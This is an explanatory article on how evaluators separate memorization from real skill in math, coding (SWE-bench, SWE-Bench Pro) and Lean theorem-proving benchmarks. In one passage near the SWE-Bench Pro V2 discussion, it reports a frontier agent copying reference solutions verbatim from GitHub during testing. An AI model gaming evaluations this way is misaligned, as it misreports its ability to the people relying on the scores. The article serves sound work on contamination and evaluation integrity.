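Evaluators often count the problems that a model solved originally but failed after an alteration, and inconsistency affects this count too. When Hao and colleagues gave variables descriptive names, the 18 models together failed 30% of the problems they had solved before. Their average accuracy fell by less than one point, however, because they also solved nearly as many problems that they had previously missed. Most of the failures therefore cannot be a sign of recall. Evaluators should also ask the original question several times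 to find out how often the answer changes without any alteration.

### The drop on old problems minus the drop on new ones

An evaluator can correct for difficulty and inconsistency by altering two sets of problems. One set is older than the model's training cutoff, and the other was written afterwards. The model cannot have memorized the new originals, so any drop on the new set has another cause. Subtracting it from the drop on the old set leaves the part that familiarity could explain:

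familiarity = (old originals − old variants) − (new originals − new variants)

Suppose a model's score falls from 80% to 68% on the old problems and from 60% to 55% on the new ones:

| | Originals | Variants | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old problems | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| New problems | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Difference | | | 7 points |

The comparison with the new problems shows that alteration alone lowers the score by about 5 points, which leaves 7 of the 12 points for familiarity. Without the new problems, the evaluator might attribute all 12 points to recall.

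This is the difference-in-differences method that Lesci and colleagues applied to checkpoints. It similarly assumes that, without familiarity, the alterations would lower both scores by the same number of points. The evaluator should therefore alter both sets by the same procedure and match them for topic and difficulty. In this example the sets are not well matched, because the model scores 20 points higher on the old originals. If the alterations instead lowered both scores by the same proportion, the old score would fall from 80% to about 73%, and familiarity would account for about 5 points rather than 7.

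The evaluator also needs many problems to get a reliable result. Suppose each set has 100 pairs of problems. In the old set, the model solves only the original in 20 pairs and only the variant in 8, a net loss of 12 points. In the new set, it solves only the original in 15 pairs and only the variant in 10, a net loss of 5 points. The difference between the losses is 7 points, with a standard error of about 7 points and a 95% confidence interval from −7 to 21. At these rates, the evaluator would need just over 400 pairs in each set for the interval to exclude zero, but the AIME benchmarks have only 30 problems per year.

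Repeated attempts reduce the error from inconsistency, but they don't make 30 problems representative of mathematics. Variants of one problem are not independent evidence either, so Kutakh's 1,000 pairs provide less evidence than 1,000 separate problems would.

High scores also make recall hard to detect. If a model can solve 98% of the original problems without memory, memorizing all of them can raise its score by at most 2 points, so recall can account for a drop of at most 2 points. DeepSeek-R1 solved every AMC 2023 problem and an average of 99.2% of the altered versions. Its scores would look much the same whether it had memorized all the answers or none. Very low scores are just as uninformative, because the score of a model that solves hardly any originals can barely fall.

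*VAR-MATH* contains the numbers for a rough comparison of this kind but doesn't make it. If models had memorized the 2024 AIME problems more thoroughly than the 2025 ones, they should have lost more points on the altered versions of the 2024 problems. By the loose score, six of the 13 models did, and the other seven lost more on the 2025 versions. Those seven include the four largest models, though some of these may have trained on both contests.

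Oat-Zero-7B, which is based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, stands out. Its score fell from 34.0% to 22.3% on the 2024 problems and from 9.2% to 8.4% on the 2025 ones, so the 2024 drop was 10.9 points larger. Its base model came out in 2024, before the 2025 contest, so exposure to the 2024 problems is a plausible explanation. But 10.9 points is only about three problems out of 30, and the most extreme of 13 results is often partly luck.

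### Remembered methods

A small drop, or none, doesn't rule out recall, because a model may have memorized the method rather than the answer. Multiplying 45 by Alicia's speed and dividing by 30 solves every version of the cycling problem in *VAR-MATH*, so a model that has memorized this method will get them all right.

The same can happen with much harder problems. A 2011 Putnam problem concerns spiral paths through a grid of points whose coordinates run from 0 to 2011, and asks how many points cannot be the end of such a path. The published solution lists these points, and there are 10,053. Gulati and colleagues changed 2011 to 4680, which makes the answer 23,398. The list contains 5N − 2 points in both versions, where N is the largest coordinate. The hard part is finding which points belong on the list, and the new number doesn't affect that, so a model that has memorized the list only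 has to recount the points.

Changing a condition is a better test of this. Sun and colleagues describe a 2025 benchmark, MATH-Perturb, that has simple variants the original method still solves and hard variants it doesn't. If Beth leaves 50 minutes late, a model that applies the original method will answer 27 instead of 33. The new problem is harder, so a lower score is weak evidence by itself. But the evaluator can predict the wrong answer that a remembered method would give and count how often it appears.

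That count also needs a baseline, because a careless solver who has never seen the problem could overlook the delay and answer 27 too. If models give the old method's answer to 15% of altered old problems and 4% of altered new ones, familiarity could account for the extra 11 percentage points. An evaluator can make this comparison even when overall scores are nearly perfect, as long as enough errors remain to count.

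If a score is meant to show whether a model can solve the same kind of problem with other numbers, it doesn't matter whether the model learned the method from a published solution. But a correct answer to such a variant doesn't show that the model could have found the method itself.

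## Do coding models solve repository tasks or recognise them?

Much of a programmer's work is changing a repository, the collection of files that makes up a software project. The best-known test of this skill is SWE-bench, whose tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. Each task starts with an issue, such as a bug report, that a project's maintainers later resolved. The model gets the issue and the repository from before the fix, and has to write a patch, a set of changes to the files. It never sees the tests used to judge whether the patch is right. Some tests fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed, and others check that the rest of the program still works. The maintainers' patch is the reference solution.

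In the original study, *SWE-bench* (2023), the model SWE-Llama resolved 0.70% of the tasks. OpenAI later had engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500 whose descriptions and tests seemed fair. It released this selection as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and it became a standard measure of programming ability. The best score had reached 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting results on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for stopping. Many of the tasks that models still failed had faulty tests, and models had trained on the solutions, since all the tasks come from 12 popular open-source projects.

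### When only memory can pass the test

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the maintainers' solution that a correct patch does not need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description never mentioned, and 5.1% had other problems.

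The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3, and nobody audited the other 362 in the same way. But the 82 flawed tasks already make up 16% of the benchmark. If all of them reject sound solutions, a perfect programmer who had never seen the projects would score about 84%, and could score higher only by guessing what the tests require.

One of these tasks concerns pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of Python code. The task is to make it read type hints, notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The maintainers put part of their solution in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests load that function by name. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a programmer who solves the problem but calls the function `read_type_hint` will fail, while a model that remembers the maintainers' patch will pass.

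Faulty tests therefore give models that have trained on the projects an advantage over equally skilled models that haven't, as well as adding random errors to the scores. They can also reveal recall, because a model can't easily work out a name that the tests require but the issue doesn't imply.

OpenAI noticed signs of recall when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2", which are later versions of the software. This is good evidence of recall, though possibly of Django's release notes rather than the patch. Some of the other 30 successes may have been lucky guesses.

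### Reciting a fix without the repository

To look for recall more systematically, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for details of every task. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns with each model. Another model then checked that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed too much. Each of the three models reproduced the reference patch or exact details of the task description for some tasks. OpenAI published examples but not how often this happened.

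How strongly a correct patch suggests recall depends on what the prompt contained. In one Django task, a rule for valid usernames accidentally allowed a line break at the end. The fix replaces `$` with `\Z` in a search pattern. An experienced Python programmer who read the issue would probably make the same change, so a matching patch from a model that had also read it would be weak evidence of recall. But Gemini 3 Flash produced the fix, the file's location and the correct line numbers when its prompt identified the task only as `django__django-11099`, which is stronger evidence because the fix can't be deduced from that ID.

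Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code that a patch to the astronomy library Astropy had removed. It had clearly trained on the code, but any model that attempts the task can read those lines, because they were in the repository before the patch. Remembering them gives a model little advantage unless it also remembers that the maintainers deleted them, which could help a great deal.

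A baseline from outside the benchmark helps separate recall from good guesses. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues in which models had to name the file that needed changing. They succeeded up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench projects and up to 53% for other projects. Issues often mention a feature or an error message, and file names tend to describe what the files do, so models could probably achieve much of the 76% without remembering the particular fix. The 53% is an imperfect baseline, because models may have trained on the other projects too.

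*Cross-Context Verification* proposes asking a model for the same fix in several separate sessions, on the theory that a memorized solution will stay the same while a reasoned one will vary. This works badly for predictable fixes, since a competent model might replace `$` with `\Z` every time because it is the obvious solution.

Anthropic's filter for SWE-bench results is meant to allow for such cases, according to online notes on the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, titled *SWE-bench* and *Benchmark Contamination*. A Claude model compares each patch with the reference and estimates the probability that the tested model had memorized it. Copied code and distinctive comments raise the estimate, but overlap that any competent programmer would produce does not. If the estimate for any model's patch exceeds the threshold, Anthropic removes that task from every model's score. Mythos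 Preview kept a substantial lead over earlier models at every threshold.

Verbatim copying is therefore unlikely to explain that lead. But the filter would probably miss a model that had memorized only which file to change, or a memorized patch that was also the obvious fix.

### The same program under different names

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) begins with a similar test of recall. Human experts divided each SWE-bench Verified issue into pieces and revealed them to a model one at a time, starting with the most general. The model also received the task's ID, but not the repository, the tests or the patch. After each piece, the experts checked whether the model's reply contained correct details they had not yet revealed.

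They sorted the results into four grades: no recall, recall of the affected files or functions, recall of how the fix works, and recall of lines from the patch or tests. Every model showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks and reached the highest grade on more than 18%. The experiment included no issues from after the models' release, so it is unclear how often the models were guessing. A correct file name was enough for the second grade, and Liang and colleagues found that models can often supply one for projects outside the benchmark.

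The main experiment tested whether familiarity raises scores. The researchers built a system called SchrodingerRepo that changes how a repository looks without changing what the program does. It makes four kinds of change:

1. A language model rewrites the issue in different words, and a second model and a human engineer check that the meaning is the same.
2. New names replace the project's own names for files, functions and classes. For example, Django's `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, and `Ledger` replaces `Query` in other names too. Names from Python itself and from outside libraries stay the same.
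3. Functions and classes appear in a different order within each file, except where one has to come before another.
4. A language model rewrites the code near the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same.

Only the agent sees the new names. A translator converts its commands back into the original names before they run, and the final patch goes through the ordinary SWE-bench tests. After reordering or rewriting code, the researchers ran the project's tests to confirm that the bug was still there and everything else worked. They made these two changes only in files that the reference patch touches, to save computing time.

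The results below are the percentage of tasks solved in a single attempt, averaged over three differently altered versions:

| Model | Original | New wording | New names | New order | Rewritten code | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 43.0 | 43.4 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 43.4 | 44.6 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 66.8 |
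| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | – | – | – | – | 42.3 |

All four changes together lowered scores by 6.0 to 14.4 points. New names had the largest effect of any single change, and for DeepSeek-V4-Flash they accounted for the entire drop. New wording made little or no difference, so the models were not relying much on the exact text of the issue.

Gemini's 14.4-point drop is not comparable with the others because the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall. If recall were the cause, we would expect a larger drop on those tasks than on the other 200, but the researchers did not report Gemini's results on the other 200. A drop of 14 points on the familiar tasks and 3 on the rest would be much better evidence of recall than the 14 points alone.

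The models also took more actions on the altered repositories than on the originals. GPT-5.4-mini took 76% more, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash took more than twice as many. Over 80% of the extra actions were for exploring the repository, for example by searching and reading files, and less than 20% were for editing and testing.

In one Django task, an automatically generated method overwrites a method the user wrote. With the original names, an agent searched for the method in the folder where Django keeps its database code and soon found the fault. When the names were changed, it explored much more widely before finding the same code, and took 217 actions instead of 37 to write the same patch. The original issue had supplied the search term, but the agent also seemed to know where Django keeps this kind of code.

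### How much can 110 newer tasks rule out?

A drop in performance after renaming does not necessarily come from recall, because names carry meaning. A programmer who has never used Django can guess that `QuerySet` has something to do with database queries, but `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting, so anyone would find the renamed version harder to understand.

Chen and colleagues addressed this by altering tasks that the model could not have memorized, as in the old-minus-new comparison for mathematics problems. They used 110 tasks that postdate the release of GPT-5.4-mini, taken from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding recent GitHub issues. The model solved 17.27% of them both in their original form and with all four changes. The researchers conclude that the changes do not make tasks intrinsically harder.

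The data don't support a conclusion this strong. The model solved about 19 of the 110 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, its score fell by 11.2 points, or 24% of the original score. On the new tasks, an 11.2-point fall would mean 12 fewer solved tasks, but a 24% fall would mean only four or five fewer.

Random variation could easily hide the smaller loss. The researchers report the overall rates but not how many tasks changed from solved to unsolved or the reverse. If 12 did, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.5 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of about seven tasks to a gain of about seven. The control would make a loss of 12 tasks unlikely, but it could not exclude a loss of four or five. If tasks changed at the same rate, the researchers would need about 500 new tasks to have a good chance of detecting a 24% fall.

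The number of actions may be better evidence, because it uses all 110 tasks, not just the solved ones. On the new tasks, the alterations increased GPT-5.4-mini's actions by 8%, compared with 76% on SWE-bench Verified. If the loss of meaningful names were the main reason for the extra searching, the increase should have been large on the new tasks too. The two sets may differ in other ways, such as the size of the projects, but the contrast suggests that familiarity matters.

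It may be familiarity with the project rather than with the particular fix. Chen and colleagues found that the extra work was greatest in old, widely used projects, which models have probably seen many times in training. An engineer who has worked on Django for years also finds bugs in it faster than a newcomer. This familiarity is part of a model's competence if you want to predict how well it will fix next month's Django bugs, but the score on the renamed version is probably the better guide for a company with private code.

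### Sudden drops under small changes

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tested eight open coding models on 19 benchmarks by making small changes to each item. They assume that a model's performance will collapse after a slight change to an item it has memorized, but decline gradually on an item it understands. To illustrate this, they show that when they disturbed the text, GPT-4o's ability to complete a Shakespeare poem fell abruptly, while its ability to complete a recent BBC article declined steadily.

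For each item, they made five increasingly altered versions. If the item was a description in English, a language model paraphrased it. If it was code, they replaced more and more variable names with random ones. The model answered each version three times, and the researchers averaged its performance. The sensitivity of item X is the largest fall between one version and the next:

sensitivity(X) = max over j of [m(j) − m(j + 1)]

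Here m(j) is average performance on version j, and version 0 is the original. (The paper also defines m as a distance from the correct answer. A distance rises as performance gets worse, so the formula works only if m is performance, as it is in the paper's algorithm.) Three invented items show how the measure behaves:

| Item | m(0) | m(1) | m(2) | m(3) | m(4) | m(5) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
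| Sudden fall | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Gradual fall | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Poor from the start | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The highest sensitivity for code generation was about 0.8, for the model StarCoder on APPS, a collection of programming problems. This supports the method, because StarCoder's training data included APPS. But the training data also included CodeContests, another collection of problems, and StarCoder's sensitivity there was much lower. The method therefore seems to have detected one of two known cases of exposure.

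Djiré and colleagues were surprised to find low sensitivity on two benchmarks. Sensitivity was only 0.2 to 0.4 for Defects4J, a collection of 854 bugs from real Java projects, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for other program-repair benchmarks. Defects4J has been public since 2014, and many people suspect that models have memorized it. For CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws and their fixes, sensitivity was below 0.1 for every model. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned general patterns from these bugs instead of memorizing them.

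Poor performance could produce the same result, as the last row of the table shows. If performance cannot go below zero, sensitivity cannot be higher than the model's best performance on the item. On CVEFixes, models had to detect vulnerable code. A model that calls all code vulnerable will give the same answers however many variables the researchers rename, so its sensitivity will be zero. The researchers report sensitivity without the models' accuracy on the original items, so a reader cannot tell whether a low figure reflects a robust skill or none. The Defects4J figures are harder to explain this way, since a fall of 0.4 requires a starting performance of at least 0.4.

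Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that a model may still recognize an altered item if it has seen many copies of the original. Their only change to code was renaming, which leaves much of a program's structure for a model to recognize.

High sensitivity is also ambiguous because, as the researchers accept, a model may fail an altered version through lack of knowledge. Random errors also raise the measure, because it takes the largest of five differences. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each answer right regardless of the version, its expected sensitivity is nearly 0.5. The researchers reduced this problem by using settings that make a model's answers less random. But the sensitivities of 0.4 to 0.7 they found when models wrote tests for programs could still reflect inconsistent skill as well as memorization.

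### Answering questions without the code

Evaluators can also remove the repository and test how much a model still knows about it. *Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions about ten of the SWE-bench projects, such as where a program decides which function should handle a web request. Each model answered under three conditions. In the closed-book condition, it saw only the question. In the code-only condition, it could search the repository, but the researchers had deleted all comments and documentation. In the documented condition, it could search the full repository, including comments and documentation.

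Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the questions and model answers after exploring the code. Another model, GPT-5.4, graded the replies for accuracy, completeness and specificity, and the researchers converted the grades into a score from 0 to 1. These are the averages for four models:

| Questions | Closed-book | Code-only | Documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 528 answerable from the code | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.864 |
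| 100 that depend on documentation | 0.629 | 0.860 | 0.931 |

On the 528 questions, access to the code raised the average score by 0.357, so the models could not have answered most of them fully from memory. Documentation added almost nothing, as the researchers intended, since they had removed from the model answers any claims that nobody could verify from the code.

Zhang and colleagues treat the closed-book score as a measure of what models remember, but reasonable guesses can also raise it. Many web frameworks work in similar ways, so a model could describe a typical one without knowing Django. The grading partly rewards such guesses, because a third of the score depends on whether the answer mentions particular files and functions. On the documentation questions, Claude's closed-book answers scored 4.05 out of 5 for specificity but only 3.05 for accuracy. Asking the same kinds of question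 about a project that began after the models' training cutoff would show how well they can score by guessing.

The code-only score doesn't rule out recall either. A model that can open the files still remembers what it knew before, and the researchers kept the original names, which could remind it. The design therefore measures how much reading the code adds to a model's prior knowledge, but not how well the model would do without that knowledge. Testing that would require changing the names, as Chen and colleagues did, and the researchers suggest such an experiment for future work.

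They also acknowledge that they did not compare the automatic grades with human judgements. If the grader makes similar errors in each condition, this matters less for differences between conditions than for the absolute scores.

### Newer tasks and better tests

A model cannot remember the fix for a task if the fix was written after its training data ended. But tasks soon become too old to test newer models this way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, so the SWE-rebench tasks from March that Chen and colleagues used as a control would no longer rule out recall for that model. Even new tasks come from existing projects, whose older code the model may know well.

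Scores on old and new tasks are not directly comparable. GPT-5.4-mini scored nearly 30 points lower on the SWE-rebench tasks than on SWE-bench Verified, but the newer tasks may be harder, and some may have faulty tests.

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks, 731 of which are public. In its probes, OpenAI had found fewer signs of recall on Pro than on Verified, and no model had reproduced a complete reference patch. By July 2026, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation that month, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

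Some of the tests omit a requirement and also accept only code with a mistake in it. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 of the tasks, describes one from a program called flipt. The maintainers added an operator to check whether a value is absent from a list, but by mistake it checked whether the value was present. They later corrected this, but the benchmark uses the original tests, so a correct solution fails and a model that reproduces the faulty code from memory passes. A commenter who audited the whole benchmark wrote that it tests models' ability to "read maintainers' minds (or to have memorized them)".

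In October, Dan, Da and colleagues released a corrected version of the benchmark (*SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 2026). They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. In 141 of these 480 tasks, the main fault was that the tests required something the instructions did not state. After rewriting an instruction, they gave it to an engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference patch, and they kept the change only if the engineer's solution passed.

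One of the repairs is evidence against recall. A task from the security scanner vuls asks for the name of an application whose details the program cannot read. The instructions implied that the answer was `Sample.app`, but the tests accepted only `Sample`. None of the systems the researchers had tried solved the original task. Once the instructions said to drop the ending, all five systems solved it. A model that remembered the reference patch well enough to use it would have passed the first time. Similarly, every system had failed 18 of a group of 27 tasks before the researchers repaired the instructions. These failures don't show that recall is rare in the benchmark as a whole, because the researchers found many of the faults by examining tasks that models had failed.

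Agents can also look up a fix during the test, which requires neither recall nor competence at the task. With internet access, one frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks. When the researchers blocked GitHub, it still passed 237 of them. In the new version, an agent can connect only to the model that runs it, and the researchers removed the fixes from the repositories' history.

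Under these conditions, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9%. Dan and colleagues point out that the fixes are older than the models, and that blocking the internet does not rule out memorization during training. Pass rates this high make recall hard to detect, as do nearly perfect mathematics scores. An evaluator could still rename everything in the repositories and count how many more actions the agent needs, because that number can rise even if the pass rate stays near 100%.

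An alternative is to write tasks from scratch. *RoboBugBench* (2026) describes DeepSWE, a set of original tasks with no previously published solutions, as giving up some realism to prevent contamination. DeepSWE's tests also seem to be better. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a language model to grade the tests of several benchmarks, with people reviewing the results, and 110 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks met the standard, compared with 461 of SWE-Bench Pro's original 731. But with only 113 tasks, the score of a model that solves half of them has a standard error of nearly 5 points, which is about as large as the effect of renaming on some of the models that Chen and colleagues tested.

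## Does a machine-checked proof show that the prover can reason?

The tests in a coding benchmark can reject a sound patch or accept a faulty one. Lean checks proofs much more reliably. As *ProofBridge* (2025) explains, Lean builds a complete formal proof in the background while the tactics run. A small program called the kernel then checks this proof against the basic rules of Lean's logic. Tactics sometimes produce incorrect proofs, according to *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022), and rely on the kernel to catch them. Most proofs also use theorems from Mathlib, which have already passed the same check.

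If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from its hypotheses. But the kernel also accepts proofs copied from the training data, so acceptance doesn't show whether the model recalled the proof or worked it out. An evaluator can rule out a copied proof only if nobody had proved the theorem before, as with some recent AI results.

An evaluator also has to make sure the kernel checked the proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let the `apply?` tactic report success on a theorem the kernel had never checked. At least three of the proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug.

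Automatic checking can even make recall more useful. Evaluators usually report pass@k, the share of theorems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose a model reproduces a remembered proof only once in a thousand attempts. With 32 attempts, it has a 3% chance of proving the theorem. With 8,192, its chance is 99.97%, because Lean can identify a single correct proof among the failures. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists several published scores that took 8,192 attempts or more. Recall too unreliable to matter on most benchmarks could therefore matter a great deal here, though the same is true of a lucky guess.

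### How Lean narrows the next step

This theorem is about three real numbers, and the second line is its whole proof:

```lean
example (a b c : ℝ) (h₁ : a < b) (h₂ : b ≤ c) : a < c := by
  exact lt_of_lt_of_le h₁ h₂
```

The hypotheses `h₁` and `h₂` are a < b and b ≤ c, and the goal is a < c. Mathlib names many theorems by giving the conclusion and then the hypotheses in order, with "of" before each one. It abbreviates "less than" to `lt` and "less than or equal" to `le`, so the theorem needed here is `lt_of_lt_of_le`. A model that has learned this rule can work out the name without having seen the theorem, and Lean accepts the two hypotheses only in this order. The model could also have written `linarith`, a tactic for inequalities, but choosing one of two standard proofs is very weak evidence of recall.

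A line of a proof that looks unusual can also follow from the problem. Leang and colleagues print a proof about a rectangle with sides a and a + 9 and area 360. One step gives a tactic the hints `sq_nonneg (a - 15)` and `sq_nonneg (a + 24)`. The equation a(a + 9) = 360 has the solutions 15 and −24, so a capable model could work out the numbers in the hints, just as it could work out 408 after "17 × 24 =".

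### The same exercises with unfamiliar definitions

If provers have become good at Mathlib rather than at proving theorems, they should do worse when the definitions change. *TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 150 exercises from Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I*. Tao's Lean version of the book defines many concepts itself, including the natural numbers and limits, instead of using Mathlib's definitions. Each exercise came with the definitions needed to state it.

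The researchers then paired each exercise with a version that used Mathlib's definitions. GPT-5.1 wrote these versions, and the researchers checked that they compiled and had the same meaning. Human reviewers still found problems in 33 of them and corrected them. Some of Tao's definitions have no exact counterpart in Mathlib, so the reviewers accepted small differences if the point of the exercise and the proof strategy stayed the same.

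| Model | Attempts | Mathlib's definitions | Tao's definitions | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 128 | 69.3% | 41.3% | 28.0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 128 | 70.7% | 37.3% | 33.3 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 128 | 72.7% | 49.3% | 23.3 |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 128 | 50.0% | 22.0% | 28.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 64.7% | 52.0% | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 60.7% | 46.0% | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 70.0% | 47.3% | 22.7 |

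The first four models are specialized provers, and the other three are general-purpose. GPT-5.1 had the best score on Tao's version even though it had far fewer attempts than the specialized provers. Taylor and colleagues think the general-purpose models are better at using definitions in the prompt.

The drop was much larger for exercises that needed many special definitions. On the 35 exercises that needed none, the specialized provers averaged 68.1% with the Mathlib version and 67.1% with Tao's. On the 34 that needed ten or more, they averaged 53.4% with Mathlib and 6.4% with Tao's. Tao's version is therefore no harder in itself, and Taylor and colleagues conclude that the provers generalize poorly to new definitions.

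But two statements can mean the same thing and take different amounts of work to prove. In one exercise, about induction that runs down from a number n instead of up from zero, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved the Mathlib version in 64 of 128 attempts and Tao's version in none. Mathlib supplies the basic facts about addition and order that the proof needs. With Tao's natural numbers, the prover had to prove those facts first, as would a mathematician given only the same definitions.

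*TheoremBench* (Pham, Karimov et al., 2026) measured how much such facts can help. It tested provers on classical theorems, first on their own and then with the earlier results used in the original proof as extra hypotheses. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's success rate rose from 5.3% to 26.3%, and Goedel-Prover-V2-8B's from 5.3% to 12.3%. Kimina-Prover gained less than two points, and an older Goedel model gained nothing. The extra hypotheses save work but also reveal which facts matter, so the improvement does not come only from supplying missing lemmas.

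Missing lemmas could therefore explain much of the drop on Tao's exercises, and the longer prompts and unfamiliar notation may explain some of the rest. An evaluator could test the first explanation by also giving the provers every result the textbook has proved before each exercise. If the gap remained, the more likely cause would be unfamiliarity with the textbook's definitions, which is different from having memorized the proofs of the Mathlib versions.

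### Altered competition theorems

A more direct test of recall is to alter theorems that the model may have memorized. Leang and colleagues did this with miniF2F, a benchmark of school competition problems in Lean. For each of its 244 test problems, GPT-5.5 wrote five altered statements, for example by simplifying, generalizing or reformulating the original and by changing names and numbers. The researchers kept the two whose text differed most from the original, which gave a new benchmark of 488 statements called MiniF2F-ALF.

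Every prover did worse on the altered statements. With 32 attempts, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B fell from 88.1% to 83.6%. The researchers had trained their own provers on data altered in similar ways, expecting this to make them more robust. The smaller one lost only 2.9 points, but the larger one fell from 89.8% to 85.0%, a slightly bigger drop than Goedel-Prover-V2-32B's.

The researchers also report how many statements four of the provers could prove:

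| | Original statements | Altered statements |
|---|---|---|
| All four provers succeeded | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| Some succeeded | 7.8% | 4.3% |
| None succeeded | 9.0% | 13.9% |

The main change is an increase in the number of statements that none of the four provers solved. All four may have memorized the same public problems, or some of the altered statements may be false or much harder. Leang and colleagues checked that every statement was well formed and compiled in Lean, but a false statement can pass both checks. To separate these explanations, an evaluator could try to prove the negation of each of the 68 statements that no prover solved.

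The table also casts doubt on the researchers' view that altering the benchmark makes strong provers easier to tell apart. They cite the two 32-billion-parameter provers, which disagreed on 17 altered statements and 9 originals. But the provers were tested on twice as many altered statements as originals, so the rate of disagreement hardly changed.

### Equivalent statements

An evaluator can avoid false variants by proving each variant equivalent to the original. In *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) made 5 to 15 versions of each of the 488 miniF2F problems, for example by reordering terms or changing notation, and used Lean to certify that every version was equivalent to the original. A prover that depended only on the mathematics would be equally likely to prove any version of a given problem.

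These are the results with eight attempts per problem:

| Prover | Validation: original | Validation: rewritten | Drop | Test: original | Test: rewritten | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 57.7% | 51.6% | 6.1 | 51.7% | 47.4% | 4.3 |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | 58.6% | 53.9% | 4.7 | 52.9% | 49.5% | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 78.4% | 71.1% | 7.3 | 61.7% | 59.7% | 2.0 |

After rewriting, all three provers' scores fell more on the validation problems than on the test problems. Developers may use validation problems to choose between versions of a model. Olejniczak and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had come to depend on the form of those problems. This comparison is similar to the old-minus-new comparison for mathematics problems, with the test half in place of new problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's score fell 5.3 points more on the validation half, which is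 reasonable evidence of familiarity. For the Goedel provers, the differences of 1.8 and 1.3 points could easily be chance. The test problems are public too, so the comparison cannot detect familiarity that affects both halves equally.

Rewriting a theorem can also help a prover. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 failed some original problems in all 64 attempts but proved a rewritten version in all 16 attempts. Since the rewriting steps are tactics, Lean can turn a proof of the new version into a proof of the original. On a set of altered inequality problems, splitting 64 attempts between each statement and seven rewritten versions of it raised DeepSeek-Prover-V2's score from 37.3% to 45.5%. Failure on one version of a theorem is therefore weak evidence that a prover lacks the skill to prove it.

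### Keeping test theorems out of the training data

Developers can try to prevent recall by removing test theorems from the training data. Searching for copied text works poorly in Lean, because renaming the variables changes the text but not the theorem. Leang and colleagues used five checks and discarded any training example that failed one of them:

1. They standardized the formatting and variable names, then looked for identical statements.
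2. They looked for shared runs of text, ten words long in English and five in Lean.
3. They used a language model to look for statements with similar meanings.
4. They compared statement trees, which show how Lean parses a statement, after renaming the variables in a standard way. The statements a + b = b + a and x + y = y + x then have the same tree.
5. They compared tactic skeletons, meaning the sequence of tactics in a proof without its names and numbers. This can catch a copied proof even if someone has renamed everything in it.

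Leang and colleagues chose a shorter run for Lean because its text has lower entropy, but low entropy also makes chance matches more common. If an English word carries 5 bits of surprisal, a run of ten words carries 50 bits, and unrelated texts will almost never share it. If a Lean token carries 2 bits, a run of five carries only 10, and two unrelated passages will match about once in a thousand comparisons. Hypotheses such as `(h₀ : 0 < a)` appear in many theorems. The short run does catch copies in which renamed variables break up longer matches, but it also discards many unrelated theorems.

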